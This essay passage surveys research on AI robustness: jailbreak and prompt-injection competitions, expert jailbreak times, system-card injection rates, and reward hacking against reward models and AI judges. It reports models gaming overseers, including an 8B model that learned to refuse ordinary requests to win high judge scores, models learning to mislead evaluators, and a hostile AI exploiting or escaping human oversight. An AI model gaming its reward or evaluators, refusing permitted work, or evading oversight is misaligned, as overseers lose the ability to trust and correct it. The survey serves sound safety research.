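Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared models that differed mainly in size. The Pythia models they used ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They trained each model to sort texts, for example into spam and ordinary email, then attacked it by adding short strings of characters to the texts, which didn't change the correct answers. The attack success rate was the share of a model's correct answers that became wrong after the attack.

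Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the smallest model was fooled almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth of its size. Size made no difference on a task comparing the lengths of two words. Results were similarly mixed for a second model family, Qwen2.5.

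Adversarial training was much more reliable. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total. They were also better at resisting attacks that differed slightly from those in their training, but no model of any size reliably resisted attacks that differed more.

Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defence. If *D* is the computation spent on adversarial training and *A* is the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, their results roughly follow:

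*A* = *k* × *D*^*s*

The exponent *s* was below 1 for every model size, so a defender who doubled *D* forced the attacker to spend less than twice as much. With an exponent of ½, the defender would have to quadruple spending to double the attacker's. But *k* was higher for larger models, so the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, the attacker of a large enough model would eventually have to spend more than the defender. This is a long extrapolation from small models that mostly classified texts, but it suggests that capability could matter even if developers have to spend on robustness, because a larger model may benefit more from defensive training.

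Training that improves a model in other ways can also make it less safe. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested models after successive stages of training and found that they became less safe after two later stages, which taught them to match people's preferences and to answer checkable questions correctly.

### Reasoning time

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, provide better evidence that robustness comes with capability. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spent reasoning. In one test, they inserted a message into an arithmetic problem to try to make the model answer 42 regardless of the question. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained hostile instructions.

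As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The researchers only gave the models more time to reason, which also improves ordinary performance, and did not train them to resist these attacks. They contrast this with larger-scale initial training, which had provided little if any robustness by itself.

However, extra reasoning time did not reliably help when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers seeking help with misuse could often word a request so that answering it did not clearly break the policy, and their success rate did not fall as the model reasoned for longer. Human graders often disagreed about whether these answers broke the policy.

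Later work narrowed the result further. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller, openly available models, but extra computation made them less robust if attackers had access to the intermediate reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning added the most robustness to models that were already fairly robust, and that model size did not explain the pattern. Similarly, search protected the Go program KataGo best after its developers had trained it on ring positions. In both cases, extra computation seems to increase the benefit of defensive training more than it replaces that training.

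### Two public competitions

Laboratory attacks are usually automated, but people can be more inventive. In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models. The models acted as agents, with simulated tools and rules to follow, in 44 scenarios such as handling medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes, or roughly one in 29. The success rate per session was 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model and 27.1% for indirect ones. Every model repeatedly broke its rules in every kind of task it faced.

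The researchers then collected the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single attempt worked in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure for most models was close to 100%.

More capable models did only slightly better. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and scored higher on tests of ability, but it was not proportionally more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different success rates. The UK's AI Security Institute, which co-sponsored the competition, found that scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, accounted for about a tenth of the differences in the models' robustness (R² = 0.097).

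A follow-up competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), had almost the same result. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack usually counted as a success only if it made the model do something harmful and hide this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between GPQA scores and success rates was −0.31, so the more capable models were somewhat harder to attack. However, a correlation of that size would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the two were unrelated.

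Neither result proves that capability is irrelevant. The correlation of −0.31 comes from only 13 models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7, a strong tendency for more capable models to be safer, to +0.3. The comparison is also confounded, since companies that build very capable models may spend more on defending them. But the results do show that capability is not a dependable guide to how well a model resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

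The evidence that more capable models are harder to exploit is slightly stronger within one company, because its models probably share much of their training. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against the smallest, Haiku 4.5. But this comparison covers only three models, and a developer may not defend all its models equally.

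For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of weaknesses to exploit.

### How long experts need

Another way to measure robustness is the effort an expert needs to break a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests of two leading models released six months apart. Experts focused on biological misuse and looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. They needed 10 minutes for one model and more than 7 hours for the other, about 40 times as long. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

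The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours could be due to greater capability or better defences. The institute attributes it mostly to companies' work on safeguards, and a second comparison supports this. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the same tests, describes a single model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. The talk concludes that "the improvement is driven by effort and investment, not model capability." A general gain in understanding should have protected the model on all these topics, but its defences were strong mainly where the developer had concentrated them.

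Not every model since then has taken longer to jailbreak. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the institute's team had recently got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

The gap between companies was even larger than the gap between topics. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues) tried 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques on four leading models. Of these combinations, 1,000 were random and 500 were guided by an expert. The paper counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields.

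| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran the tests. It does not mean that someone could break these models for that amount. The zeros do not mean that the models are secure either, because the tests left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, and such attacks are often the most powerful.

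Newer models were not always more robust. Grok 4.5 had none of the universal jailbreaks for biology that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it had about as many or more in each of the other four fields, and random search found more in total. This pattern fits the developer having worked on biology better than it fits robustness improving automatically with each upgrade.

### Hostile instructions in the 2026 system cards

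Developers publish some test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's are the most detailed on hostile instructions. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared four companies and found that in spring 2026 Anthropic reported results for four kinds of agent, some after repeated attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for one kind, and Google published no such test for its Gemini 3 models.

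Anthropic's figures show large improvements in resistance to prompt injection. In late 2025, a single attempt at a very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would have worked more than 99% of the time, so the model seems to have resisted attacks well in some situations and poorly in others. By July 2026, on a different Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack worked in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 used a web browser.

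Strong average results can obscure a weakness in one setting. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding task, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and allowing 200 attempts raised the success rate to 78.6%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in GPT-5.6. Attacks typed directly into a chat rarely succeeded, but those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

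Comparing successive system cards cannot separate the effects of capability and defensive work, because a newer model usually has more of both. Testing the same model with and without extra safeguards isolates the effect of those safeguards. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, Anthropic's safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The company relies on the same distinction when it sells its most capable model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but that Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. Fable would not need these safeguards if capability alone made it robust enough.

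Some upgrades have brought little improvement. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test but overall resisted attacks on agents about as well as earlier models. Anthropic found that that model's successor, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Overall, the evidence suggests that developers have to work on robustness separately, though greater capability can make that work more effective. Larger models learn more from each round of adversarial training, and longer reasoning helps models apply clear rules to unfamiliar attacks. But a capable model can still be easy to break if its developers have done little defensive work.

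### How far does the comparison with Go extend?

Attackers have some of the same advantages against language models as against KataGo. Developers usually keep a model frozen between updates, and every user faces the same one. Attempts are cheap, as the $58 estimate for Grok shows. Weaknesses also carry over from one system to another. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, and 44% to 81% of them worked, depending on the model. The ring attack also worked on other Go programs, but much less often until a human adapted it.

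Attacks that beat a well-defended model tend to beat weaker ones too, but none of the sampled attacks on a weaker model, Qwen3 VL, worked against Opus 4.5. In this respect, language models seem to rank more consistently than the Go programs did, since the program that beat KataGo lost to beginners.

Models that anyone can download are the closest parallel to KataGo. An attacker can study a private copy for as long as their budget lasts, and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded. The AI Security Institute found that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals such a model was trained to give.

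A Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves on each turn, but an attacker can send a language model almost any text, and often images and files, so there are far more possible weaknesses to find and repair. Training on known attacks is therefore less likely to cover all of them.

Go also has an agreed winner, while people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. The measured success rate of attacks therefore depends partly on what the judges count as a success. In the 2026 competition, an AI judge scored most of the models' final replies from 0 to 10, and an attack had to score more than 7 on every criterion to succeed. The organisers chose that threshold from past experience and did not test alternatives. Some reported weaknesses may be disagreements about policy, unlike the capture of a ring of stones in Go.

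Finally, companies can respond to attacks much faster than the Go researchers did, and in more ways. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it three days later because of a jailbreak related to hacking, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The model returned on 1 July with a new filter. The security company F5 says Anthropic reported that the filter stopped the known technique in more than 99% of tests but also flagged some legitimate coding requests. A company can also ban users who keep attacking its model, and a chatbot, unlike a Go program, can refuse to respond to a suspicious request.

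The 99% figure measures resistance to a known technique, as KataGo's early results against the original ring attack did, so it calls for the same caution. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 two weeks after its return, which is encouraging, but they did not use the kind of adaptive attack that exposed the limits of KataGo's repairs.

### Don't people have blind spots too?

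People fall for confidence tricks, forged emails and optical illusions, so it may seem unfair to expect a machine to have no exploitable weaknesses. Some of the more successful attacks in the 2026 competition resembled the pressure that swindlers put on their victims. About one in 200 attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, and a careful employee would be doing well to be deceived that rarely.

People usually reply that nobody can copy a person and query the copy a million times. An employee who receives a second strange request may become suspicious, warn colleagues or call the police. An attacker who fails against a chatbot can often start a new conversation with a model that remembers nothing, and keep trying until something works. In the competition, people made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 alone. A successful attack may also work against every copy of the model at once, while a trick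 that fools one employee may not fool the next.

This difference is not absolute, because swindlers also make millions of attempts by sending the same message to millions of people, and they need only a few replies. But they cannot practise on an exact copy of the person they want to deceive.

The reply explains why a model's weaknesses are easier to find and to exploit on a large scale, but it doesn't show whether a model has more of them than a person does. Neither competition tried the same attacks on people, so there is no human baseline for these success rates. A bank clerk might be just as exploitable if an attacker could rehearse against a perfect copy of the clerk.

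For some attacks, though, the comparison with people is fairly clear. The strings that Howe and colleagues added to emails and film reviews did not change the right answer. The design guaranteed this for some tasks, and the researchers read a sample to check it for the others. A person could still tell that a review was favourable when the model no longer could. KataGo's failure with the ring was the same kind of mistake, one that ordinary people do not make. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks have a history of such mistakes and suggest that longer reasoning is beginning to reduce them.

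## What does the record imply for using AI to oversee AI?

Language models produce far more work than people can read, so developers use other models to score, check and monitor it. These overseers can be accurate on ordinary work and still have a weakness like KataGo's. Training a model on an overseer's scores can turn such a weakness into a serious problem, because training reinforces whatever gets a high score.

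### The overseer as a target

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, an overseer scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more common. The overseer may be a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It may instead be a judge, which is a language model given instructions for grading. If the overseer gives some bad answers high scores, training makes those kinds of answer more common too.

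Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, who also worked on the Go attack, therefore treat the model in training as an adversary of its overseer. In their research agenda, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), they worry more about weaknesses in the "helpers" that guide training than in the main system. A main system with good aims is not necessarily dangerous even if it has a weakness, but a weak helper can give the main system the wrong aims.

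The conditions of the Go attack match those of training closely:

| Go attack | Training against an overseer |
|---|---|
| Each version of KataGo stayed the same while the attacker trained against it | The overseer usually stays the same during a training run |
| The attacker could play again after every loss | The model produces new answers after every low score |
| Any legal win earned the reward | Any high score earns the reward, deserved or not |
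| The attacker never became good at Go | The model need not become good at the task |

The model does not have to intend deception. The Go attacker began as a random network and found the ring through trial and error.

The Go attacker could not have beaten KataGo by playing well, so it could win only with a trick. A model in training, however, can often earn a high score by giving a good answer. As long as that is easier than using a trick, training improves the model.

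### One error in 100,000

Suppose an overseer wrongly approves 1 output in 100,000. A single random output then has a 0.001% chance of slipping through. If a search produces *n* independent outputs, the chance that at least one slips through is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*

A search through 100,000 outputs would have about a 63% chance of fooling the overseer, even though a developer who tested it on 1,000 bad outputs would probably find no mistakes.

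How much this matters depends on how rare good work is. Suppose the overseer approves every good output and about 1 in 100,000 bad ones. If 1 output in 1,000 is good, a search over 100,000 outputs yields about 100 good ones and one bad one that the overseer approves, so about 1% of approved outputs are bad. On a task so hard that only 1 output in a million is good, an equally accurate overseer approves about ten bad outputs for every good one.

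Reinforcement learning differs from a simple search, because a single lucky output has little effect unless the model produces more like it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured this by training a small model on maths problems. The judges were language models that compared each reply with the correct answer, and some of them accepted meaningless replies. One approved a single symbol as the answer to 63% of the problems. For each kind of meaningless reply, the researchers calculated:

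exposure = *N* × *p* × *f*

*N* is the number of outputs in each training step, *p* is the share of outputs that are of this kind, and *f* is the share of these that the judge wrongly accepts. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the kind with the highest exposure. The kind with the highest judge error rate was exploited first in only six of those runs.

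In those runs, the model never exploited a kind of reply whose exposure was below 1.92. With 256 outputs per step, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 gives an exposure of about 0.0026, roughly 750 times below that level. Such a rare error could mislead a large search, but the model would probably not have learned to exploit it in these 300-step training runs. The researchers also had to plant the meaningless replies in the starting model because it almost never produced them on its own.

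### Measured quality against true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic demonstration that training can exploit an overseer. They needed more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with both. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score, which represented true quality, rose at first and then fell.

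The gain in true quality, *R*, followed one of two formulas, depending on how they optimised:

choosing the best of *n* outputs: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The distance *d* measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α reflects the benefit of optimising, and β reflects the damage.

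In the first formula, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. But choosing among more outputs increases *d* very slowly. If quality peaked at 1,000 outputs, the formula implies that the gain would not disappear until about 50 billion. Reinforcement learning can increase *d* much further.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Training them on more comparisons also helped. Gao and colleagues warned that their language models were too weak to actively manipulate an overseer, and that the pattern might change with stronger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

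### Fooling stronger judges

Newer judges can reason before they give a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with judges that score immediately, using reference scores from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Every model trained against a judge that did not reason ended up with very high marks from that judge while its reference score fell. Using larger judges only delayed this.

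One model with 8 billion parameters, trained against the reasoning judges, learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that made the refusal look correct. The researchers found this in all of the roughly 100 answers they inspected, even though the training had seemed to work because the reference scores also rose. On a public creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, the model scored 89.6%, slightly ahead of the far stronger DeepSeek-R1.

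This is the closest parallel to the Go attack. A weak model beat much stronger ones with a trick that would fool almost no one who had asked for an essay and received a refusal. The trick also worked on judges that had not scored the model in training. The reasoning judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b, which may explain why the trick worked on that model, but the judge had no such connection to GPT-4.1.

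*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a model trained on its own judgements of its answers to school maths problems. The model approved 72% of its answers before training and 94% afterwards, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the inflation in approval disappeared.

Zhou had kept the model's accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning before answering. The gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a more accurate model can gain less by exploiting its judge. When the model could reason, it got about 84% right and the gap was only 9 percentage points. As in the selection example, the danger is greatest on tasks that the model usually fails.

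A strong judge can also apply its instructions well and still reward worse answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. The judges marked each answer against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. A weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many items as a strong one.

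But even when the model was trained with the strong judge, its medical answers became longer and less accurate. Three leading models chose these answers over the original model's on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original answers on 78% without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, and very little penalised mistakes or padding.

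### Updating the overseer

Defenders of current practice point out that an overseer only has to be right about the outputs the model produces now, not every possible output, and that developers can retrain the overseer as those outputs change.

Gao and colleagues' second formula supports this in principle. If developers update the overseer *k* times at equal intervals, and each update works as well as the last, the model can move *k* times as far before quality peaks, and the peak is *k* times as high. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expected it to fail if the intervals became too short.

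The Go record also offers some support. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the attacks took far more computation than the repairs, so a developer who frequently repairs an overseer could make exploiting it slow and computationally demanding. But each repair left other weaknesses open. Lyu and colleagues found the same in two runs where they blocked the kind of reply that a model had exploited first. The model began exploiting another kind only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

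One of the study's judges held up. It wrongly accepted each kind of meaningless reply on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model exploited it. This is encouraging, but the study covered only 14 known kinds, and a judge that resists those may still accept others.

Developers can also look for weaknesses before training begins. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a method much like the Go attack. It trains a model to find answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Developers can then retrain the reward model on these answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics in advance. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead removes some of the rubric's items at random in each step. This should make any single item harder to exploit, but the same judge still scores the remaining items.

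Updates also depend on someone noticing the exploitation, which they can't do from the overseer's own scores. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the weak judge's scores were still at or near their highest when training ended, long after quality had stopped improving. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to study when exploitation begins, but in ordinary training nobody knows the biases in advance.

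### Limiting optimisation

Because true quality rises before it falls, developers could simply stop early. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far they can safely go. If *M* is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is how far the model may move from its starting point (Gao and colleagues' *d*²), the achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

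√min(log *M*, *K*)

Once *K* reaches about log *M*, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Collecting more comparisons raises this limit slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%, if every comparison is relevant. The formula fitted the experiments well, although these also used a large model in place of people.

A common way to limit optimisation is to penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. Liu and colleagues found that such a penalty did not prevent exploitation.

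Stopping training at the right moment requires an independent sign that quality has peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues derived one from the model's probabilities by comparing how likely it was to give the same answers with and without the rubric. In every run, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the point where a panel of stronger judges gave the best scores. But the panel also used the rubric, so the signal would not have revealed the rubric's faults.

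Stopping early is probably the most dependable of these measures for a developer who wants modest improvements. It is less useful for one who wants a system to become much better than its overseer, because that requires further optimisation.

### Combining dissimilar overseers

Suppose three overseers each approve 1% of bad outputs. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only one bad output in a million, but if they share a blind spot, all three may approve as many as one in a hundred. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same issue about alignment methods in general, since each can fail under some conditions and combining them helps less if they fail together.

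Zhou tested this with judges from three companies' model families. After a model was trained against a single judge, about 65% of its wrong answers still won approval from all three. Training against all three together raised the share of wrong answers that they all approved from 41% to 73%, and it also made a fourth judge that had played no part in training easier to fool.

The Go programs also shared a weakness. All of them misjudged rings of stones, as did the later transformer, so a panel of such programs would probably have given the same wrong answer. The original attacker seldom beat programs it had not trained against, but mostly because those programs happened to choose different moves.

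Changing how an overseer works may help more than adding more overseers like it. Zhou's judge still approved 72% of wrong answers when told to recalculate the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou then hid the model's answer to each problem until the judge had solved the problem itself, and used the judge's verdicts as the training reward. The judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers.

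However, this works only if the overseer can solve the problem. On programming tasks, the same requirement made the weakest judge slightly easier to exploit, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method is therefore least helpful when the overseer is much less capable than the system it oversees.

### Human checks and verifiable work

People noticed the trick in Liu and colleagues' experiment as soon as they read the answers, just as amateur Go players can see that a ring of stones is in danger. Human checks work best once an exploit has become common. If 3% of a model's outputs contain an exploit that a person would recognise on sight, someone who reads 100 outputs at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If only 1 output in 100,000 does, the chance is about 0.1%.

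Training on human feedback can also teach an AI system to fool the people who evaluate it. Gao and colleagues recall an experiment in which a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. Zhou cites a 2025 paper showing that language models can learn to mislead their evaluators in this way. Human checks are therefore more valuable when they are kept out of the training reward, so that the model does not learn to pass them.

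For some work, developers can replace the overseer's opinion with a direct check. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one, run code against tests, or check every step of a formal proof. These checks are the strongest protection where they exist, although the false proof of the Collatz conjecture showed that even a proof checker can have an exploitable bug. A check also covers only what it specifies, so code can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought to include. No program can verify that medical advice is clear, relevant and sensible for a particular patient.

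The best arrangement probably combines direct checks wherever possible, overseers that work in different ways, limited optimisation between updates, and human readers whose verdicts are not used in training. None of these experiments tested all four together.

### Would blind spots help humans against a hostile AI?

The Go attack may also give some reason for hope, since people could perhaps defeat a hostile superhuman system by exploiting its blind spots, if it has any.

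The Go results offer some hope that people could defeat a hostile AI system more capable than they are. Pelrine gave a Go program nine stones and won, so even an enormous advantage in ordinary skill does not guarantee victory. The same attack also worked on similar programs, so people might not need access to a hostile system to find its weaknesses. The system might also be unable to repair them, since KataGo's developers knew about its weakness involving rings of stones and still struggled to fix it.

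According to the FAR.AI agenda, even superintelligent systems might remain exploitable. The agenda describes this as a volatile situation that might end with systems constantly exploiting one another, deterring one another or agreeing not to attack.

However, people needed a trained program to find the ring. The program had frozen copies of KataGo that it could query freely and lose to as often as necessary. A hostile AI would have strong reason to deny people these conditions. It could change its behaviour after an attack, and humans might not survive a first defeat to try again. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also suggests that a well-aligned system might improve itself enough to remove its weaknesses, and a hostile one might do the same.

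Go also limits both players to legal moves on one board. KataGo could not hide, look for weaknesses in Pelrine, persuade someone to help it or refuse to play. A hostile AI could look for people's blind spots while they were looking for blind spots in it.

Blind spots seem more likely to undermine oversight than to help people in a conflict with an AI system, because a model in training has a fixed target and many attempts, while people in a conflict might have neither. Developers are the exception, because they have a copy of the system before any conflict begins and can attack it as Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo. They would then have to decide whether to repair any weakness they found. Repairing it would remove a possible defence against the system, but leaving it open would let criminals or other AI systems exploit it too.

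## How should a superhuman claim be tested?

The right test depends on the claim. Testing a claim about average performance requires a large sample of ordinary games or tasks. Even a very large sample isn't enough to test a claim that nobody can reliably beat the system, which requires searching for the opponent most likely to beat it.

### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For large *n*, the bound is approximately:

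*p* = 3/*n*

After n games without a loss, the 95% upper limit on a system's loss rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 games without a loss are still consistent with a loss rate of up to 1%, and Master's 60 wins in a row against professionals are consistent with up to about 5%. The formula gives slightly too high a limit for short runs. For AlphaStar's ten private wins, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. That limit does not apply to any single version of AlphaStar, because the professionals faced a different version in every game.

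Repeated games are not always independent. If a program always answers the same moves the same way, a tester could play one game 300 times and learn no more than from playing it once.

The bound also applies only to the mix of opponents in the sample. If a fraction *q* of opponents use a certain style, and the system loses to that style with probability *f*, its overall loss rate is at least *qf*. An overall rate of 1% or less therefore means that *f* is at most 0.01/*q*. This limits *f* to 10% for a style that a tenth of opponents use, but the system could still lose every time to a style that only 1 in 100 use.

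Endangered large rings in Go are rarer still. David Wu estimates that they occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. At that rate, a tester who watched 300 ordinary games would have at least a 74% chance of seeing none. But an opponent can deliberately aim for a ring in every game, so against such an opponent *q* no longer matters and the tester needs to know *f*.

### Training an opponent

One way to estimate *f* for the worst opponent is to freeze the system and train an attacker against it. Timbers and colleagues developed a general method that produces an approximate best response. Like the Go attacker, their attacker uses the target's policy to predict the target's replies. In card games, it estimates the hidden hands much as Lisý and Bowling's poker attacker did.

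The researchers first tested the attacker on targets whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Against moderately good strategies in seven small games, it won between 94.9% and 99.9% of the most any opponent could win. Without a check like this, a tester cannot tell whether an attack failed because the target was strong or because the attacker was poor.

On larger games, the estimates could be far too low. The attacker won 1.26 big blinds a hand from a reconstruction of the poker program Slumbot. Lisý and Bowling's much simpler attacker had won 4.02 from the original after they manually adjusted its betting options. In Go, the new attacker won about 20% of its games against one copy of AlphaZero and 40% against another. The researchers then raised the estimate to around 90% by training the attacker in stages, as Wang and colleagues later did against KataGo.

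The copy that lost 40% of its games to the attacker was the stronger one in ordinary play, winning about 77% of its games against the other copy. A developer who compared them only with each other would have chosen the one that seemed easier to exploit. But the attacker's win rates are only lower bounds on how often each copy can be beaten, so a better attacker might have found the other copy easier to exploit.

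The amount of training an attacker needs can distinguish between targets that are similarly exploitable. In Leduc poker, a strategy that always folds and a more sophisticated one were almost equally exploitable, but the sophisticated one was harder for the attacker to beat.

### Searching for difficult situations

A trained attacker may keep using the first trick that works, but a tester usually wants to find more than one weakness. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID, a program that searches for many different situations in which a system plays badly. They tested it on TiZero, which plays simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days and was much better than earlier programs.

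MADRID places 20 players and the ball on the pitch and lets play continue for a short time. It does this once with a reference team against TiZero and once with TiZero against itself. The reference teams were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that came with the game. A result is 1 if the first-named team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. MADRID then calculates:

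regret = result(reference, TiZero) − result(TiZero, TiZero)

The regret is 1 if the reference team scores from a position where TiZero does not score when playing against itself. MADRID averages four repetitions to reduce the effect of luck.

The program divides the pitch into 160 areas and stores the worst position it has found for each combination of ball area and reference team. It repeatedly takes a stored position, moves the players and the ball slightly, and keeps the new position if its regret is higher than that of the one stored for that area. Since every area has its own entry, the search cannot focus on a single weakness.

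Testing random positions revealed very little. Average regret was slightly below zero, as expected when TiZero is the stronger team. But in about 90% of the positions MADRID found, a weaker reference team did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal and failed to tackle an opponent who ran slowly past three defenders.

These findings do not show that TiZero would lose a match. MADRID can put the players anywhere, while a real opponent would have to reach the position through play. Each test also lasted only 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full game. And because MADRID keeps the highest of many scores, some positions may have been selected by luck. A tester should replay the positions and then check whether an opponent can reach them from the start of a game. The ring in Go can be reached this way, because the attacker began from an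 empty board.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

When a developer adds a defence, testers must search for weaknesses again, using an adaptive attack (one designed against that defence). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper about image classifiers, adds that any later change to the defence requires a new adaptive attack.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) accepts tests against an attacker who is unaware of the defence only as a sanity check, because such an attacker is not hard to stop. It also says that an adaptive attack should almost always do much better than one that ignores the defence, so if the two do equally well, the tester has probably designed the adaptive attack badly.

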